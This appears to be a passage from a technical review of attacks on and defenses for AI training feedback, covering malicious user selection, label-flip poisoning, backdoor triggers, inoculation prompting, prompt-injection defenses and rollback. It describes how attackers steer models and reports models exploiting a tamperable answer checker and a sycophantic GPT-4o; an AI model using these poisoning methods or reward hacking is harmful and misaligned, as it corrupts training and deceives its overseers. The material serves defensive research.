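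Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A product's developer might be able to use it to measure how much of the rise in goodbyes came from the reward for predicted hearts and how much from the rest of the training. The framework concerns reinforcement learning in general, and this application to user feedback is an inference.

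### Many rounds of selection

The simplest model of repeated retraining comes from image generators. A user sees several outputs and picks one, and the developer trains the next version only on the picked outputs. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) proved that if users choose honestly, the generator converges on the outputs they like best. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, added malicious users to this model.

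Each user picks an output with probability proportional to a weight, which is u(y) for honest users and v(y) for malicious ones. If φ is the share of malicious users and each user chooses from a very large number of outputs, the probability of output y in the next round is

$$p_{t+1}(y)=p_t(y)\left[(1-\phi)\,\frac{u(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[u]}+\phi\,\frac{v(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[v]}\right].$$

With no malicious users, each round multiplies an output's probability by its weight and rescales the result. If the weight is exp(r(y)), the probability after n rounds is proportional to p₀(y) exp(n·r(y)), where p₀ is the original model's distribution. Reinforcement learning with reward r and a KL penalty of strength β has the same optimum when β = 1/n. Ten rounds of selection can therefore move the model as far from the original as one full run of reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, and each further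 round lowers the equivalent β.

Now suppose there are two outputs, a good one and a bad one, and the model starts by producing each half the time. Honest users make up 90% of the total and weigh the good output 1.1 to 1, a very mild preference. The other 10% weigh the bad output 9 to 1. In the first round, honest users pick the good output 52.4% of the time and malicious users pick it 10% of the time, so its new share is

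0.9 × 52.4% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 48.1%.

It falls to about 36% after ten rounds and about 10% after a hundred, and eventually settles at 1.25%. A tenth of the users can outweigh the rest because their preference is much stronger.

If p is the current share of the good output, the change in one round is

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{0.1\,(1-\phi)}{1+0.1p}-\frac{8\phi}{9-8p}\right].$$

The factor p(1 − p) from the two-response example appears again, so change is slow when either output is rare. The terms in brackets are the pulls of the honest and malicious users. The malicious pull weakens as bad outputs become more common, because most of the outputs malicious users could pick are then already bad. Setting the bracket to zero gives a final share of (0.9 − 8.9φ)/0.8, limited to the range from 0% to 100%.

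| Share of malicious users | Final share of the good output |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 90% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 1.25% |
| 11% | 0% |

The final share of each output doesn't depend on where the model starts, as long as it sometimes produces both, because the users' preferences stay fixed and keep pulling the model toward the same balance. When a model is trained on majority votes instead, an early lead for one output tends to decide the outcome.

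The result also depends on how many outputs each user sees. If each user sees only two, a choice affects the result only when one is good and the other bad. From such pairs, users in the 10% example pick the good output 48.1% of the time on average, whatever its current share, so its share declines toward zero without reaching a balance. This decline occurs when the malicious share is above about 5.6%.

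### When hostile choices reverse progress

Wei and Zhang also give a condition that applies to any number of outputs. The average of u never falls if u and v have a positive or zero covariance under the current model, meaning that malicious users don't generally favor outputs that honest users dislike. People who click at random have the same v for every output, so the covariance is zero and their choices only slow the model's progress, much as random checker errors do in the analysis by Rad and colleagues.

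If the covariance is negative, this guarantee no longer holds, but decline is not certain. In the example, the covariance is −0.8p(1 − p), which is negative whenever both outputs occur. Yet with 1% malicious users, the model still ends up producing only the good output. The outcome also depends on the strength of the honest users' preference and the share of malicious users.

The researchers tested the theory on a model that generates small pictures in ten categories. The simulated users preferred the categories in a fixed order, with airplanes first. In each round, the model produced 50,000 images and trained on 25,000 selected from them. Without an attack, airplanes became steadily more common. The attacker was a rival company that knew the users' preferences from its own product. It flipped 20% of the preference labels, chosen to make the covariance as negative as possible while keeping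 the labels from looking too unusual. After repeated rounds, the model mostly produced the three categories that users liked least.

In a single round, the attack also canceled most or all of the improvement that honest selection produced. The average reward, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.36 after honest selection and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the attack. A model that matched the original dataset would average about 5.5, because the dataset has equal numbers of each category. Flipping 20% of the labels at random did less damage, but the results varied widely between runs.

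The attack requires the rival to see the model's current outputs and plan new flips each round. Frequent retraining doesn't by itself prevent this, since anyone with an account can sample the latest version. The experiments used image models and simulated users, so they don't show how large a share of users would have to be hostile to steer a chatbot. The proofs also assume that every round of training fits the selected data perfectly.

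### Adding real data

Developers can mix original, human-made data into each round. The next table gives the final share of the good output in the two-output example, assuming that the good output makes up half of the human-made data.

| Real data in each round | Honest users only | With 10% malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 68% | 39% |
| 50% | 52% | 48% |

Training on real data moves the model's outputs toward the mix in that data, whoever does the selecting. This limits the damage from malicious users but also removes most of the benefit of honest feedback. In Wei and Zhang's image experiments, adding real pictures likewise brought the categories closer to their original proportions but didn't move the model toward what users preferred.

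The practice of adding real data comes from research on *model collapse*, a loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on synthetic data. Collapse can occur without an attacker or any selection of outputs. An output with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and a model that learns only from that sample may stop producing it. Fresh real data can restore outputs lost in this way.

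User selection moves the model in a particular direction, but its outputs can remain well made. In the image experiments, quality did not fall significantly even under attack, so a developer who checked only for signs of collapse could have missed the change. Honest selection also reduces variety by concentrating the model on the outputs people like best, so a loss of variety alone doesn't show which process caused it.

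The two processes can combine. If the malicious users in the 10% example left after the good output had fallen to 1.25% of all outputs, honest users would bring it back to half in about 46 rounds. But if the developer trained on only 200 outputs per round, a round at the 1.25% level would have an 8% chance of not including the good output. The model would then stop producing it, and honest users could no longer select it.

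### Whether faster updates help

Updating more often speeds up both correction and capture, because the formulas measure time in rounds of retraining. A hundred rounds would take about three weeks with Cursor's five-hour updates and more than eight years with monthly releases. This comparison overstates the difference, because each round in the formulas retrains the model fully on the selected outputs, and a five-hour update probably changes the model much less.

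Fresh data has an advantage when the feedback is sound. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on outputs from an older version of the model risks pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. When Nie and colleagues trained on conversations with the latest version instead of earlier ones, one measure of engagement rose by 10.6% and another by 1.6%. If a false claim began to appear in ordinary answers and users recognized it, frequent updates would let their downvotes take effect sooner.

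But a fast loop can learn only from reactions that arrive quickly. Cursor's users typically respond to an edit within an hour. A person may take weeks to discover that flattering advice was bad, and even Meta's measure of whether new users stayed was based on days 8 to 14. By then, a model updated every five hours could have been trained dozens of times on first impressions. Replacing first impressions with a slower signal is difficult. When Zhu and colleagues selected responses by predicted long-term return alone, the predicted gain was less than half of that from the mix of 26 signals, because the predicted returns barely differed between responses.

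On-policy training can also change a model in ways that selecting from existing responses doesn't. When the same mix of signals was used as the reward, on-policy GRPO lengthened the mental-health chatbot's replies from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Training offline on preferences between the starting model's own responses achieved a similar predicted gain in about a seventeenth of the computing time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a reward that is safe for choosing among responses can be unsafe as a target for on-policy optimization.

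People also need time to notice a problem. OpenAI took about two days after completing its release to conclude that GPT-4o was behaving badly, long enough for nine updates at Cursor's pace. Restoring an earlier version is much faster than waiting for honest feedback to undo the change, but the company must know which version was the last good one. If the shift is spread over dozens of updates, each version may look almost identical to the one before it.

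## Which defenses carry over

A rollback can undo an attack only after someone notices it. Other defenses act earlier, on the prompts, the labels, the weight updates or the teacher. Researchers have usually tested each one in a single kind of training, so they often can only infer whether it would work in another.

### Who writes the prompt

In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, one person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A provider could split these jobs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A hostile rater would then have to wait for a suitable prompt, and a hostile prompt writer would need a stranger to approve the false answer. The drawback is that often only the person who asked knows whether an answer helped. Splitting the jobs also does nothing against attacks that need only prompts, such as Guo and colleagues' poisoned math problems. The split is a proposed defense, and nobody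 appears to have measured how well it works.

A provider could also check how likely the rated answer is without the user's special instructions. If a false answer has a probability of 0.5 under the attacker's prompt and 0.001 under the plain question, the instructions made it 500 times as likely, and the provider could discard the rating. This too is only a proposal, and it has gaps. An honest request to answer in French would produce an equally large ratio, and insecure code would often pass because models write it without being asked to. The closest thing to a test of this idea is Blagoev and colleagues' token check in decentralized training, which stopped an arbitrary phrase but not a false equation.

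### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the bad behavior in the training data but adds an instruction that asks for it. The developer drops the instruction after training, which should remove most of the behavior. Two teams introduced the technique in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

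Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model entirely on code that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. The technique also reduced flattery, toxicity and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. On clean data, it did not significantly harm the skills the researchers were teaching, though in one setting the model became worse at following instructions.

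Adding an instruction to the training prompts can weaken a backdoor even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. Tan and colleagues built a dataset of 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a trigger and 6,000 secure ones whose prompts did not. Models trained on it gave misaligned answers to other questions when the trigger appeared. Adding an instruction during training that said the model misbehaves only when the prompt contains an unusual token largely disabled the trigger. Instructions that described the misbehavior but mentioned no trigger worked much less well, so the developer still has to guess what kind of attack to describe.

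Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behavior less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model in general. The two-response example shows the same effect. Fine-tuning on a response pushes its logit up by 1 − p, so if the instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out the behavior more strongly before training usually protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. However, changing a single word in one instruction, from "behave" to "respond", made it much less effective.

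Both teams used supervised fine-tuning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tried the technique in reinforcement learning, using an answer checker that the model could tamper with. Two Qwen models exploited this loophole nearly 100% of the time when given an instruction that pointed to it. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the models almost stopped cheating.

The behavior remains in the model, though, and other prompts can bring it back. In Tan and colleagues' tests, telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still make it misbehave more broadly. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to keep the instruction itself from becoming a broad trigger by giving the clean examples a mix of other prompts, including neutral ones and ones that negate the instruction. Another difficulty, reported in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), is that instructions asking for harmful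 behavior often fail to produce it, possibly because the model refuses.

### Why the attacker's instruction doesn't inoculate the model

Hillel and colleagues' attack seems to contradict this. The attacker's instruction stays in the training prompt, as inoculation requires, yet the false claim still appears in tests without the instruction. Hillel and colleagues note that people often assume behavior learned in such contrived contexts will not generalize.

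Part of the answer may be that the attacker instructs the model to give either of two answers at random. The instruction explains why the false answer appeared but not why the user always approved it, so the model can still learn that preference. Under KTO, an upvote moves the answer's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability of giving that answer. At p = 0.5, the update is half the maximum. If the instruction demanded the false answer and raised p to 0.99, the update would be a fiftieth of that size. The inoculation and attack results can also both hold for the same model because their baselines differ. The inoculation studies show less spread than training without the instruction, while the attack shows more spread than no training at all.

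If this explanation is right, a provider could weaken the attack by adding a line to the training prompt that asks for the approved answer. Nobody has tested this, and adding the line to every conversation would weaken the effect of honest feedback in the same way. A safer conclusion is that a provider shouldn't remove users' instructions before training, since the experiments on recontextualization found that removing them can make misbehavior spread further.

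### Correcting for wrong labels

Random labeling errors have an exact remedy if the developer knows how common they are. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips independently with the same probability ε, which is below one half. Let L(w, l) be the DPO loss for a pair in which w really is the better response, and L(l, w) the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. They want a corrected loss L̂ that equals the clean loss on average, whichever response is better:

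$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat L(w,l)+\varepsilon\hat L(l,w)=L(w,l)$$

$$\varepsilon\hat L(w,l)+(1-\varepsilon)\hat L(l,w)=L(l,w)$$

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

$$\hat L(w,l)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(w,l)-\varepsilon L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With a flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss is 1.125 L(w, l) − 0.125 L(l, w). The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model toward the better response at the start of training. With clean labels, this push would be 0.5β.

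| Loss | Correctly labeled pair | Flipped pair | Average, 10% flipped at random | Average where every label is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.5β | −0.5β | +0.4β | −0.5β |
| Corrected for 10% flips | +0.625β | −0.625β | +0.5β | −0.625β |

The correction increases the effect of every pair on training, including the flipped ones, and restores the right average because correct labels outnumber wrong ones. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' theory, the developer then needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, where ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped. That is 1.6 times as many pairs when 10% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

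The method was tested by training GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews on data with 40% of the labels flipped. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected loss reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Applying the correction to a reward model raised PPO's result from 0.78 to 0.94.

Coordinated flips violate the assumption behind the correction. With a trigger, the flip rate can be 1% overall but 100% on the triggered prompts, as in the last column of the table. On those prompts, correcting for a 10% error rate makes the attack 25% stronger, and correcting for the true overall rate of 1% still makes it 2% stronger. Setting ε to 1 for the triggered prompts alone would restore their correct labels, but the developer would have to know which prompts they were.

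Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid having to estimate the flip rate. They use a loss ℓ for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals a constant K. With random flips, the average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\ell(z)+\varepsilon\ell(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\ell(z)+\varepsilon K,$$

which ranks models in the same order as the clean loss for any ε below one half. They prove that this also covers some one-sided errors, such as an annotator's habit of favoring one company's model. It doesn't cover a trigger, since the flip rate on triggered prompts is above one half.

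### Removing the pairs an attacker would want

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) drops the assumption that label errors are random. It builds on earlier work by Yang and colleagues, which showed that in a simplified version of DPO, each flipped label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. The new method uses the length of that vector to score how much damage a flip could do. Flipping a label doesn't change its score, so an attacker can't lower the score that way. If at most K labels are false, the developer removes the K pairs with the highest scores or gives them less weight, which bounds the effect of any remaining flips.

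The researchers trained on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and flipped 30% of them, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured each policy's KL divergence from a policy trained on clean labels. When the attack flipped the highest-scoring pairs, removing those pairs cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is close to the best case for the defense, because the attack flipped the same pairs that the defense removes.

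The method helped much less against the researchers' own targeted attack, which picks label flips that lead toward a chosen policy. With the same added penalty for moving away from the starting model, the divergence was 0.130 without trimming and 0.118 with it. The guarantee also fails if the developer underestimates K, and overestimating K discards good data. When the researchers flipped a smaller share of labels, the defense could do more harm than the attack. The theory assumes a fixed dataset and fixed features, so online DPO would need a version that scores pairs as they arrive.

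### Caps, privacy and medians

A cap like InstructGPT's limit of 200 prompts per customer makes most sense if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant, and they saw the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments.

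Hillel and colleagues' fake-news attack still worked with 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 clean ones. If the number of hostile ratings matters rather than their share, collecting ten times as much honest feedback would do little. Dilution should help more when honest labels directly oppose the attack, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. With a cap of five ratings per person, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 100 ratings. The cap also has to account for any extra weight that training gives to rare thumbs-ups, and it works only if accounts are hard to create, which nobody has tested in this setting.

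User-level differential privacy limits each person's influence by guaranteeing that adding or removing one user's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^κ, where κ is a privacy level the developer chooses. (Practical versions allow a small extra probability.) The usual method limits the size of each user's contribution to an update and then adds random noise. With κ = 0.5, an attacker with one account could raise the chance that the model repeats a false claim from 1% to at most about 1.65%. With ten accounts, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, so the guarantee no longer limits that chance. The noise also makes honest feedback less useful.

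Robust aggregation replaces the average of users' contributions with something less sensitive to extremes, such as a median. If 10 of 1,000 users push the model toward a false claim and the other 990 rate unrelated answers, the average moves slightly toward the claim but the median doesn't move. Ten experts correcting a false claim wouldn't move the median either, so it is a poor way to learn about specialized subjects. The median also depends on most users being honest. Estimating how reliable each source is could preserve more of the useful feedback, and *RE-PO* also doesn't assume that all preference labels are equally trustworthy.

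### Limiting the update

A KL penalty can be applied to most of the methods, but it is poorly suited to stopping an attack that affects only a few prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts contain a trigger, and training raises the probability of the attacker's response on them from 0.1% to nearly 100%. The KL divergence on those prompts is about ln(1000), or 6.9, but averaged over all prompts it is only 0.07, so a developer monitoring the average would barely notice the change. A penalty strong enough to prevent it would also prevent much legitimate learning. A weaker penalty (smaller β) made DPO more vulnerable to poisoning in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, but the penalties that Blagoev and colleagues tried in GRPO gave little protection.

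Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, target a more specific failure, in which a reward-model error makes a bad response's advantage positive and training reinforces it. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

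Here A<sub>j</sub> is the advantage of response j, h<sub>j</sub> is the set of features the reward model computes for it, and h̄ is the average of those features over the group. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − r/Δ<sub>j</sub>, where r is the size of error the developer wants to guard against. With r = 0.2, a response with an advantage of 0.5 whose features are at a distance of 1 from the average keeps 60% of its advantage. If the advantage is 0.2 and the distance is 2, the advantage is multiplied by −1, which reverses the update.

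Ono and colleagues trained small models to summarize Reddit posts against an imperfect reward model, then had a stronger model compare the results with human summaries. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate was 21% with ordinary training and 60% with their method. The benefit was small for a larger Qwen model (89.9% to 91.2%) and absent for a smaller one. When the KL penalty was very weak, training collapsed with or without the method, so the method works best combined with a stronger penalty.

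These experiments tested the method on a reward model's ordinary mistakes, not on poisoned labels. We can infer that it should help most against light poisoning, which leaves the reward model unsure about triggered prompts. Heavy poisoning makes the reward model confidently wrong, so the method wouldn't reduce the weight of those mistakes. In distillation, neither clipping large rewards nor deleting the harmful rollouts reliably stops a backdoor.

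### A trusted copy as the teacher

Luo and colleagues point out that work on using on-policy distillation for safety typically assumes a trustworthy teacher, and Fu and colleagues urge developers to use only trusted teachers. A copy of the model frozen before training can serve as such a teacher if it is given an input without the attack.

*SecOPD* uses this idea against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. During training, the student answers with the injected text in its input. The frozen copy reads the same input without that text and scores every token the student wrote. Tokens that answer the user's question score well and those that follow the injected instruction score badly, a distinction that a single score for the whole response can't make.

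The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways and then trained a separate attacker model against each version. The table also gives results on AgentDojo, a test of whether injected text can make an agent misuse its tools.

| Training | Success of the trained attacker | Attack success on AgentDojo | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% |
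| DPO on safe and unsafe responses | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% |
| GRPO with a model as judge | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, extended the method to images, audio and video by blanking out the part of the teacher's copy that contains the injection. Attacks almost never succeeded, and a small model answered 60.1% of questions about attacked audio correctly, about the same as the undefended model did on clean audio. They did not adapt the attacks to the defense, so this is weaker evidence than the test with a trained attacker.

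Both defenses protect a finished model from hostile input, rather than from poisoned training. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to poisoned models that write by filling in masked positions instead of adding one word at a time. A student model learns from a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the poisoned model and rarely misbehaves without the trigger. The student sees prompts with and without the trigger and learns to match the teacher's clean behavior on both. This needs no clean model or correct answers, but the developer must find the trigger first. A developer could run a similar repair after most of the other training methods, though that is an inference.

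Developers must also decide whether to keep the trusted copy frozen. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) freezes it and adds safety guidance to its prompt. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a frozen teacher gave the best balance of safety and ability. Blending 5% of the student's weights into the teacher at each update caused both safety and ability to collapse. At that rate, the original model makes up less than half of the teacher after 14 updates.

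*EOPSA* (2026) reports the opposite for a small Qwen model, whose defense rate rose from 83.5% to 91.6% when the researchers refreshed the teacher every 100 steps. Neither paper involved poisoned training. If an attacker may have influenced the student, refreshing the teacher could let the corruption into the source of the labels, so a frozen copy seems the more cautious choice.

### Tests before release, and what a rollback has to undo

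Ordinary testing can put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves on ordinary prompts. If 3,000 of them produce no bad answers, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. But this doesn't show how the model responds to a trigger that none of the prompts contains. A developer could look for signs of an unknown trigger by, for example, replacing rare words with synonyms and checking whether the answers change sharply. Fu and colleagues used such replacements during distillation, but using them to test a model before release is a proposal. Asking the model directly may also provide a clue. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoored models agreed that their behavior depended on some unusual feature of the user's message.

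Checks need to be independent of the training signal. OpenAI's live tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o were not fully independent, because they counted some of the same thumbs-ups that had helped train it. Using a different model as judge may not be enough, since the invented refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiments also fooled outside judges. People should therefore read a sample of the responses as well.

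A last round of preference training on trusted labels can also help, as it did against the fine-tuning backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.

If a developer identifies a hostile account after an offline run, it can delete that account's ratings and train again from the same starting model. On-policy training makes this harder. The hostile ratings changed the model, the changed model wrote later responses, and honest users rated those responses. Deleting the original ratings leaves their effects in the rest of the log. A thorough repair would restore the last version from before the first hostile rating and use it to collect new responses, which requires saved versions and a record of which ratings trained each one.

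### Defenses by training method

In this table, "tested" means someone measured the defense against an attack or a comparable error in that kind of training. "Argued" means a mechanism or theory supports it, and "untested" means there is little evidence either way. A dash means the defense fits the method poorly. Offline training includes DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

| Defense | Offline training | Reward model and PPO | User ratings | Answer checkers | Majority votes | AI judges | On-policy distillation |
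|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people write prompts and rate answers | Argued | Argued | Argued | – | – | – | – |
| Check likelihood without special instructions | Untested | Untested | Argued | Tested in decentralized training: partial | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Inoculation prompting | Tested: effective in fine-tuning | Untested | Untested | Tested: effective | Untested | Untested | Untested |
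| Filter test-time prompts by answer type | – | – | – | – | Tested: fails on joined prompts | – | – |
| Noise-corrected loss | Tested: effective for random errors | Tested: effective for random errors | Untested | – | – | Untested | – |
| Remove high-impact pairs | Tested: small gain against a targeted attack | Untested | – | – | – | Untested | – |
| Cap each person's influence | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
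| Differential privacy, robust aggregation | Argued | Argued | Argued | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| KL penalty | Tested: partial | Tested on reward-model errors: partial | Untested | Tested: weak | Untested | Untested | – |
| SignCert-PO | – | Tested on reward-model errors: mostly effective | Untested | – | – | Untested | – |
| Clip large rewards | – | Untested | – | – | – | – | Tested: delays the attack |
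| Frozen copy with a clean input | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Tested on prompt injection: effective |
| Add real data | Untested | – | Tested on image models: limits harm and benefit | – | – | – | – |
| Independent release tests and rollback | Argued | Argued | Rollback used for GPT-4o | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
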